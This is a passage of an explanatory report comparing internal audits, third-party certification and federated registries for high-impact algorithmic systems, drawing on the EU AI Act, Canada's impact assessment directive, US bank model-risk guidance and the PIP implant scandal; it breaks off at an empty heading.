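# Algorithmic auditing of high-impact systems: internal audits, third-party certification and federated registries compared

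## What is an algorithmic audit, and how do the three models differ?

An algorithmic audit is a structured check of an automated system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria, and it ends with a reported finding. Employers use automated systems to sort job applicants, governments to decide benefit claims, online platforms to fill news feeds and hospitals to rank patients. A system is high-impact if its errors can seriously damage someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights. There are three main ways to check high-impact systems. The organisation can audit itself, an outside body can certify the system, or a public authority can keep a registry of systems and of what auditors found in them.

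The word "audit" has no agreed meaning. In a law, it may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a broad definition from a recent book, "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards attached to an AI system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of auditing hiring tools in New York, has a narrower definition, in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another normative framework. Under that definition internal audits are only self-assessment, but wider usage counts them as audits if the auditor did not build the system.

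### The parts of an audit

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that scores patients with long-term illnesses every week, and those with the highest scores get the limited places in a home-visit programme. The vendor is the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. An audit of this tool has six parts: an object, criteria, evidence, an auditor, a finding, and someone who acts on the finding.

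In an algorithmic audit, the object is the tool and the criteria are the conditions it has to meet. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* requires criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. "The ranking is fair" does not meet that requirement, but "Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the share who win a place differs by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups" does, even for readers who would choose a different threshold. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators work together, heard from industry, academics and civil society before publishing *Auditing algorithms* in 2022. It concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance.

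The evidence might be design documents, interviews, test runs or records of past rankings. The auditor weighs it and reports that the tool meets the criteria, that it doesn't, or that there isn't enough evidence to decide.

Diakopoulos stresses that audits only produce information, which others must then understand and use. The German Marshall Fund paper gives an example, though it concerned company policy more than algorithms. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. In their 89-page report of July 2020, the auditors called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would put more of the proposals into practice but would not make "every change they call for". The auditors were independent and their findings were severe, but they had no predetermined standard to measure against, and nobody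 had the power to make Facebook adopt their proposals.

### Where the practice came from

Since the 1950s, social scientists have run "audit studies", field experiments in which, for example, otherwise similar applicants of different races apply for the same jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. Sandvig, Hamilton, Karahalios and Langbort applied the idea to software in a 2014 conference paper on methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica checked the reoffending predictions that a tool called COMPAS had made for people arrested in the United States against what they did over the next two years, and reported racial bias. Work like this needs no permission from the company, and its purpose is usually to expose something.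 Legislators also drew on the financial audit, which Britain wrote into company law in 1844 and whose purpose is to reassure investors. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires audits of very large online platforms. The two purposes are still hard to reconcile, and people who disagree about the quality of an audit often disagree about which purpose it was meant to serve.

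### Evaluations, impact assessments and inspections

An evaluation measures what a system does, such as when the vendor's data scientists test how well the ranking predicts hospital admissions. Diakopoulos suggests that a check by the product team should be called an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise, because the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that performs it.

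An impact assessment, which an organisation usually conducts itself, describes how a system could harm people and how severely. The result is open-ended, typically a prioritised list of risks, whereas an auditor has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* uses this difference to distinguish assessments from audits.

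Regulators with legal powers carry out inspections. Britain's competition authority can demand data and code from a business, and the country's data protection regulator can run tests and interviews on site. The Australian competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels paying higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Unlike an audit that a company chooses to commission, an inspection is compulsory and may lead to a legal case.

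The DRCF calls all of these audits, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits* counts government inspections as external audits. The narrower vocabulary is still useful, because a hospital that reads "audited" in a sales brochure should be able to assume that the system has had more scrutiny than some tests run by the vendor.

### Governance, model and application

An auditor can examine the organisation, the model or the application. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes this division for the systems behind chatbots, but it suits a hospital tool just as well.

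A governance audit examines the organisation and its procedures. The auditor finds out who at the vendor approves a release, how staff choose the training data, and what happens after a complaint. A model audit examines the scoring software by itself. The auditor might run it on a fixed set of patient records to look for errors and for gaps between groups. An application audit examines the tool as this hospital uses it, with the hospital's own patients, nurses and cut-off for a place in the programme.

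*Auditing large language models* argues that these audits give effective assurance only in combination. In the hospital example, a model with excellent test scores can still rank patients badly if the records leave out people who are treated elsewhere. A company with excellent procedures can also release a poor model. An auditor who looks only at one hospital's rankings may find a fault but be unable to tell whether it started in the software or on the ward.

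The DRCF sorts audits by method instead. A governance audit reviews policies and documents, an empirical audit compares inputs with outputs, and a technical audit examines the code, data and methods inside the system. An empirical audit can show that a ranking disadvantages some group, but generally not why. The DRCF's paper also points out that any finding can go out of date. Developers retrain some models every week or even every day, and the earlier measurements may no longer hold after retraining.

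### Three models, one hospital

Management uses an internal audit to find out whether the tool meets the organisation's own rules and legal duties, and what needs fixing. The auditors are vendor employees who did not build the tool. They can in principle see everything, including training data, code and the record of who objected to what, and they can start before release, while the design is still easy to change. The hospital can also run its own internal audit of how its wards use the ranking. In both cases the report goes to management, and patients and rival hospitals considering the same purchase learn nothing from it unless the organisation chooses to publish it.

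In third-party certification, a body outside the vendor and its business partners checks the tool, or the vendor's management system, against a standard and issues a formal statement if it passes. This is meant for people who have no particular reason to trust the vendor. The check itself is a third-party audit, and many such audits don't lead to a certificate. The outside auditors may run the tests themselves or review the evidence from the vendor's internal audit, which is quicker but makes it easier to approve without proper scrutiny. They typically do this before the hospital buys the tool, and again at intervals to keep the certificate valid. The hospital and the regulator then know that the tool passed, but they may know little more, because confidentiality agreements often keep outcomes and procedures from the public, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes.

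A registry records which systems are in use, where, and whether anyone has checked them, which is surprisingly hard to find out otherwise. It is not an audit, because nobody tests the system to make an entry. The vendor or the hospital files the tool's name, its purpose and a contact, ideally when the tool goes into use and again when it changes. The entry can also include a certificate or a summary of an audit. Anyone may look it up, including a patient who did not get a place. In a federated registry, several authorities each run their own list but share fields and identifiers, so a researcher who finds the tool in one region's list can trace the same product in another's and see whether an auditor there found a fault. An entry is only as good as the information behind it, and if no audit took place, a registry can at most show that it is missing.

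The three models can be combined. Internal auditors produce evidence, an outside body verifies it, and a registry publishes the result. Governments and companies rarely fund all three fully, so it matters what each achieves when the others are weak or missing.

### Safety, innovation and accessibility

The obvious way to judge an audit regime is by safety, which depends on whether the regime finds faults before they hurt people and whether anyone then fixes them. An audit does not make a hospital safer if the hospital learns that a ranking is skewed and keeps using it.

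Innovation is harder to measure. An audit costs money and can delay a release, and a vendor may drop a useful product rather than pay for one. Clear rules can also help innovation, because hospitals buy more readily when they can tell which tools have been tested. The DRCF wants regulators to weigh the benefits of any new audit requirement against its costs to firms, and considers that predictable rules help encourage new products.

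Accessibility has two easily confused meanings. The first is whether organisations such as a start-up with a single product or a small rural hospital can afford to take part. This matters because most companies in the European Union are small or medium-sized. The second is whether the people a system affects can find, understand and use a result, for instance to challenge a decision. The DRCF heard that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those affected have no means of redress. A regime can be accessible in one sense but not the other. For example, a start-up may be able to afford a cheap, confidential self-check, but the patients its system affects can't see the result.

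### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines a category of "high-risk" systems that is narrower than the high-impact systems this report covers. Providers of high-risk systems must carry out a conformity assessment to show that a system meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. In most of the areas the Act lists, providers do this themselves, but some cases need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

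A system can enter the category through product law or through a list of uses. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, where the law on that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The list is *Annex III* of the Act, and it has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
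- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The hospital tool could be high-risk or not, depending on its intended use. Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential services such as health care, as well as systems for emergency patient triage. The European Commission's help page *Essential Services* classes systems that prioritise scarce home-care hours or emergency department patients as high-risk. It does not class a system that only identifies people in need of preventive care as high-risk, provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people or otherwise influence their access.

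Systems in the listed areas are exempt if they pose no significant risk. The Commission's example is software that summarises medical reports for an official who must still review the relevant information before deciding on a benefit. The provider must document why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database. These readings may change because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) was published in May as a draft. A triage tool that qualifies as a medical device must satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026).

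None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up the responsible authorities. There is therefore no record of how the Act's checks perform, and evidence on compulsory audits has to come from elsewhere, chiefly New York's hiring law and the yearly audits of large platforms.

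The Omnibus exempts systems already on the market from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after the start date. The exemption covers new copies of the same model. For example, a vendor that sells its first emergency triage tool under Annex III in November 2027 can keep selling the identical design to private hospitals without a conformity assessment. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the vendor and user have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

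## How does an internal audit work?

Most providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act will check their own work, so a lot depends on how well they can do it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed procedure. Most of the group worked at Google, and they borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance, where auditors can follow a paper trail through a product's whole development. In their procedure, employees audit a product against the organisation's declared principles before launch. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is any document or record that the development or the audit produces.

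### From scoping to reflection

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy with two clients. One runs photo booths and wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for possible child abuse.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could affect. They work mainly from the product team's requirements document and the organisation's statement of principles, and hardly examine the system itself. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes the possible harms and their severity. These harms could range from a faulty photo booth annoying or excluding some customers to a faulty screening tool contributing to a child's death or breaking up a family. Independent experts and people from marginalised groups take part in the ethical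 review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

During mapping, the auditors interview engineers and managers to establish who made which decisions and how the parts of the system fit together. They produce one map of the people involved and another of the system. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. For the booth, the list includes failures affecting customers with autism and customers from cultures where people don't smile in formal photographs.

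During artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of documents that should already exist. These include a datasheet, which records where the training data came from, and a model card, which records the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The datasheet for the booth shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes require the product team to write it, or write it themselves.

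The auditors first run the system extensively in the testing stage. They choose inputs that might trigger the failures on their list, such as faces that the smile detector could misclassify. For the screening tool, they can vary details in family profiles to see whether the model has learned biased associations with race or social class. They record the results in a risk chart, rating each failure high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity.

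In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles they started from and work with the engineers to write a plan for reducing the risks. A design history file collects the documents from every stage, and the final audit report summarises it. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, ask customers to opt in, and then approve the product. The consultancy might delay or cancel the screening tool.

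The procedure doesn't specify what result is good enough, such as how close two groups' error rates have to be. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they don't propose any. Until an organisation sets its own, the auditors have no clear point at which to fail a product. Both worked cases are also hypothetical, so they illustrate how an audit should run but don't test whether it works.

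### The three lines

Large organisations often divide responsibility for risk into three lines, an arrangement the Institute of Internal Auditors has long promoted. The first line builds and runs the product. In the second, risk managers set rules and challenge the first line's work. The third, internal audit, reports to the board and examines whether the other two are doing their jobs.

At the vendor of the hospital tool described earlier, the data scientists who built the ranking would test it first. A separate risk team would repeat the important tests and ask for changes. An internal auditor would then check whether the risk team had repeated the tests and how management had responded to the team's objections.

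The auditors in the 2020 framework do some second-line and some third-line work, because they test the product themselves and help to write the repair plan. This gives them close knowledge of the system, but at the next audit they may have to judge a plan they helped to write, which is the problem the three lines are supposed to prevent.

### Model risk management in American banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on these models. It called for validation by people with no stake in whether a model passed, and for a review of each model at least once a year. It had no size threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes in its comparison of the old and new guidance.

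On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps much of the earlier approach. A bank would normally validate a model before first using it. The validators examine whether the design, data and assumptions make sense, and compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. Monitoring continues after approval, because customers and markets change. The bank also keeps an inventory of models in use or under development. It should have the models it buys validated too, even if the vendor won't hand over the code. Internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the work themselves.

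The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. Without that influence, even a validator who understands the model thoroughly may not get it changed, because the head of lending can ignore the report.

In other respects the new guidance is loose. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. They also consider the rigour of a validation more important than the validators' position in the organisation, which gives banks more freedom over how to separate them from developers. A bank with an urgent business need can start using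 a model before validation is complete, preferably with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. In the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA still described that request as planned in its *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

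Banks are the most developed example of internal checking here, but they check for a narrow range of problems. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples are financial losses, errors in financial reports and poor management decisions. A model could wrongly refuse loans to a small group of people without costing the bank much. Other laws cover discrimination in lending, and a validator who looks only for model risk may have no reason to investigate it.

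### Annex VI of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's internal route is binding, unlike the American guidance. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, determines who may use it. Providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, from critical infrastructure to the administration of justice, follow the procedure in Annex VI, which involves no notified body. Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, can choose Annex VI only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (technical standards officially recognised by the EU) or common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, so the delay in writing standards matters most to biometrics companies. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law on that product, so a triage tool that is also a medical device may need an outside assessment.

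Annex VI is less than a page long and asks the provider for three checks:

- that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with the Act
- that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, judging by the technical documentation
- that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation

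Most of the work is preparing the technical documentation. It must cover the system's purpose and design, the origin of the training data, arrangements for human oversight, and the tests and their results, with signed and dated reports. It also covers known risks, the standards the provider applied and later changes to the system. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and in most cases registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the documents for ten years and show them to the authorities on request. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

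No outsider has to read the file before the product goes on sale. Annex VI also doesn't require the system to be checked by different people from those who built it. A careful provider can still set up three lines, but a small one could legally have its lead developer verify their own work, which would not be an internal audit in the sense used here. There is no evidence yet on which practice will be common, because the duties don't begin until December 2027.

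### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada has required federal departments to assess their own automated decision systems since April 2019, when its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect. The rules cover systems that departments developed or procured after April 2020, according to the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central office that oversees the policy. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as a visa applicant. The assessment estimates how much harm the system could do and assigns it an impact level, which determines the safeguards the department must provide.

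The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, including 55 for data, 52 for the impact on people and only 15 for the algorithm itself. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level.

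| Impact level | Score | Expert reviewers | Must a human make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None required | No |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | No |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | Yes |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | Yes |

The deduction can lower a system's level. Suppose a system scores 92 risk points, or 54%, which puts it at level III. If the department also claims 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to 78.2, or 46%, and the system drops to level II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the directive requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. At level II, the department could automate a decision that it would otherwise have had to leave to an official.

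If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to select the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about a system it bought can end up with a lower risk score than one that investigated.

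Peer review is supposed to catch such errors. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first check the answers and confirm the level, then examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model. They can come from another government body, a university, a civil society group or a private firm, and must disclose conflicts of interest. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. But level I systems don't need one, so no reviewer has to check answers that wrongly put a system at level I.

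The department chooses the reviewer and decides what to do with the report. It presents the findings and its response to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who considers them before launch. The reviewer can call a problem major but cannot block the launch. Before the system goes into use, the department must publish the assessment, along with the review or a plain-language summary. A person affected by the system can therefore read at least part of the reviewer's findings, which is rarely possible with a bank's validation report or a file under Annex VI.

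#### Have departments complied?

Early compliance was poor. The *Globe and Mail* newspaper found that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself, according to an early article in Research Money, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The newspaper also found that the defence department had failed to carry out an assessment. By August 2024, departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of which concerned the immigration department, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) by the World Privacy Forum, a research group.

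The public figures don't show how many systems needed an assessment, so it is unclear whether 22 is a lot. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the federal AI register of November 2025, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Comparing 22 with 409 would probably make compliance look worse than it is, because 86% of the listed systems are for internal use and many of those probably have nothing to do with decisions about clients. Some internal tools do support such decisions, however, so the whole 86% can't be excluded. All these counts predate 24 June 2026, which *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, gives as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

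For example, the immigration department assessed its triage system for visitor visas. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined that assessment and its peer review. The system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find applicants eligible, but only officers can refuse an application. The department rated the system level II and judged that it has "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for an explanation in the department's own words, and many of the supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, are not public.

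The National Research Council, another federal body, did the review. It praised the department's decision tree, a type of model that people can follow step by step, and recommended experimenting with more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. That seems defensible, and outsiders can judge the choice because both the advice and the department's response are public.

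Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration and closely read the roughly 5% that dealt with visitor visas. Applicants were trying to work out from each other's experiences why officers had refused them or how long they would wait. People who post on Reddit don't represent all applicants, and these posters complained mostly about refusals and delays and rarely mentioned algorithms. Still, the published assessment would not have answered their questions, because it describes the system in general and doesn't explain what happened to individual applications.

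### What insiders can see, and what they can't do

The best argument for internal audit is that employees can examine a system and its training data before launch. Outside auditors can often only send inputs to a finished product and observe the outputs, and companies tend to protect training data as a trade secret. Outside auditors also tend to start after launch, when the product may already have harmed people. In the photo booth example, the internal auditors find the gap in the training data before the client starts using the smile detector.

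An internal team can start early and needs no contract or confidentiality agreement, but the audit itself may be slow. Raji and colleagues describe the process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and consider that a virtue. Cost is harder to assess because none of the three regimes comes with published figures for a typical check. Canada offers its questionnaire free under an open licence, but it recommends that a team from several disciplines complete it, and the reviewers may need paying.

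The main objection to internal audits is that auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Both depend on the same employer for pay and promotion, and a serious finding can delay a product that the auditors' colleagues have spent a year on. Raji and colleagues concede that this makes objectivity difficult and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. Their comparison with other industries supports the worry, because the internal audits that have helped to control risk in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals are only one part of a wider system of compulsory checks. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a reminder that safety work is never finished, even in an industry with a remarkable record.

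Secrecy makes the conflict of interest worse, because outsiders can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of the auditing field, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) found that claims to have audited a system are hard to verify without clear standards, whoever did the audit, and may even increase harm.

None of these arrangements clearly gives the auditor the power to stop a launch. In the 2020 framework, auditors present their findings to leadership, which makes the decision. In Canada the department decides, and under Annex VI the provider does. The American guidance comes closest, since effective challenge requires people with the influence to change a model. However, a bank that doesn't give its validators that influence breaks no enforceable rule.

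### Do internal findings change products?

Internal audits sometimes lead a company to change or abandon a product. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its own staff found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Twitter tested its automatic photo cropping for bias before release and found none. In 2020 users complained that it seemed to favour white faces, and Twitter's researchers tested it again. This time they found modest differences in favour of white people and women, which contributed to the company's decision to largely stop using it in 2021.

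Cases like these don't give a reliable success rate for internal audits. The public knows about them because a journalist reported one and users exposed the other. If a company fixes a fault before launch, or a manager ignores one, there is usually no public trace, so the known cases could make internal audit look either better or worse than it is. It is also unclear whether the Amazon discovery came from an audit, since the people who built the tool may have made it.

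There is no systematic count of what internal auditors found, what they recommended and what the organisation then did. Outside audits have had at least some follow-up of this kind. Raji and Buolamwini retested commercial face-analysis software in 2019 and found that the companies named in an earlier public audit had reduced their error rates. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) write about a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José. They think the most important question about such assessments is how organisations respond to the evidence.

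Canada is a good place to start counting how often peer reviews lead to changes, because departments publish the reviews and the Secretariat encourages them to publish their responses as well. A researcher could match each recommendation with the department's response and check whether the system changed. For the visa triage system, the department declined one recommendation and explained why.

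## How does third-party certification work?

Certification addresses the secrecy of internal audits by having another organisation check the work and vouch for the result. A hospital that relies on a certificate has to trust the certifier instead of the vendor, but it may know just as little about the certifier. Regulated industries such as medical devices therefore have someone check the certifier as well.

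### The chain of trust

Third-party certification starts with a standard, a document that lists requirements. A certification body assesses the vendor or its tool against the standard and issues a certificate if it passes. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, describes the European version. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors private certifiers. The accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, so that authorities in one country can rely on certifiers from another.

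An accreditation body may watch a certifier's auditors at work, but it doesn't re-examine the products they approve. Accreditation may not reveal when a generally competent certifier is careless with one client.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets out how they issue, monitor and withdraw certificates. The auditors first review the vendor's documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. The vendor has to address any departures from the standard. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and repeats the full audit before the certificate expires. If the vendor persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses a visit, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually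 for no more than six months. If the problem remains, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

### Products, processes and management systems

A vendor, such as the maker of the hospital's patient-ranking tool, can seek certification for a product, a process or a management system.

| Type of certificate | What the certifier examines | What the certificate shows | What it leaves open |
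|---|---|---|---|
| Product | One version of the ranking tool, through tests and design documents | This version met the requirements under the test conditions | Whether an updated version, or the same one at another hospital, would meet them |
| Process | One activity, such as the vendor's procedure for checking patient records before training | Staff followed the procedure in the cases examined | Whether the resulting tool ranks patients fairly |
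| Management system | How the vendor assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes | The vendor has a working system for managing its AI | Whether any particular tool is safe or accurate |

Buyers can easily confuse certification of a management system with certification of a product. To help prevent this, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers to let clients put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging. A single certifier may also sell several kinds of check. In October 2026 the British certifier BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). A hospital told that BSI has assessed a product needs to ask which scheme BSI used.

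It also needs to ask what the certificate covers. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) recounts that auditors had checked a facility in the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure. The building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers. A certificate for the ranking tool could likewise cover cybersecurity and leave out differences between ethnic groups.

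### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It is open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so the vendor and the hospital could each obtain a certificate. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, on topics such as data quality and information for users, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

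The standard sets no maximum error rate. The organisation largely chooses its own targets, and it decides which of its activities the management system covers. A certificate may therefore cover one department but not the one that built the hospital's tool.

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to commercial certification bodies, which can issue certificates without being accredited. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It also has requirements on impartiality, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) counts among the existing rules on who controls an auditor. A buyer who wants assurance about the certifier as well as the company it certifies should check that an accreditation body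 has approved the certifier specifically for ISO/IEC 42001.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold fraudulent breast implants while its quality system was certified. European law required a notified body to approve the quality systems of breast implant manufacturers, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its system in 1997. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

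TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived and showed them documents that described the approved gel.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device may not comply must take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court left liability to national law.

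National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company maintained that it was itself a victim of PIP's deception.

The scandal shows why an orderly quality system is poor evidence about a product that nobody tests. A single case can't show how often certifiers miss fraud, because a certifier that refuses a bad product rarely makes the news. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. An AI vendor could cheat similarly by documenting one model and selling another.

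### Annex VII of the EU AI Act

Annex VII combines an audit of the provider's quality system with an examination of the technical documentation for each AI system. Jacobs and colleagues point out that it largely mirrors Module H1, an existing procedure in EU product law. Because notified bodies look at more than the quality system, the association of European accreditation bodies recommends that they meet ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, and not just ISO/IEC 17021-1.

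#### When a provider needs a notified body

Annex VII applies to biometrics providers, such as face recognition companies, that have not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. It also applies to those that choose it over the internal route in Annex VI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of Article 43, which also covers standards that the EU has published with a restriction. In that case, the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

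The provider can normally choose any notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission assesses systems that its AI Office supervises if the law requires a third-party assessment.

#### What the notified body examines

The notified body checks the provider's procedures for designing, developing and testing its AI, then the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model only if all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

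After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the certified systems again. These explicit testing powers go beyond those TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. But Annex VII doesn't require unannounced visits, and a provider that expects the auditors has time to prepare.

A certificate lasts up to four years for a system in Annex III and up to five for AI in a regulated product. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline. The provider can appeal. Notified bodies must also tell each other which certificates they have refused or withdrawn, so it is harder for a provider to take a rejected system to a more lenient body.

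#### What happens after a change

The provider must inform the notified body of any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new conformity assessment, which is compulsory after a substantial modification.

For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A face recognition company could therefore make such changes to its model regularly without a new assessment. How much it could change this way depends largely on how precisely notified bodies make providers describe the changes.

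#### AI in regulated products

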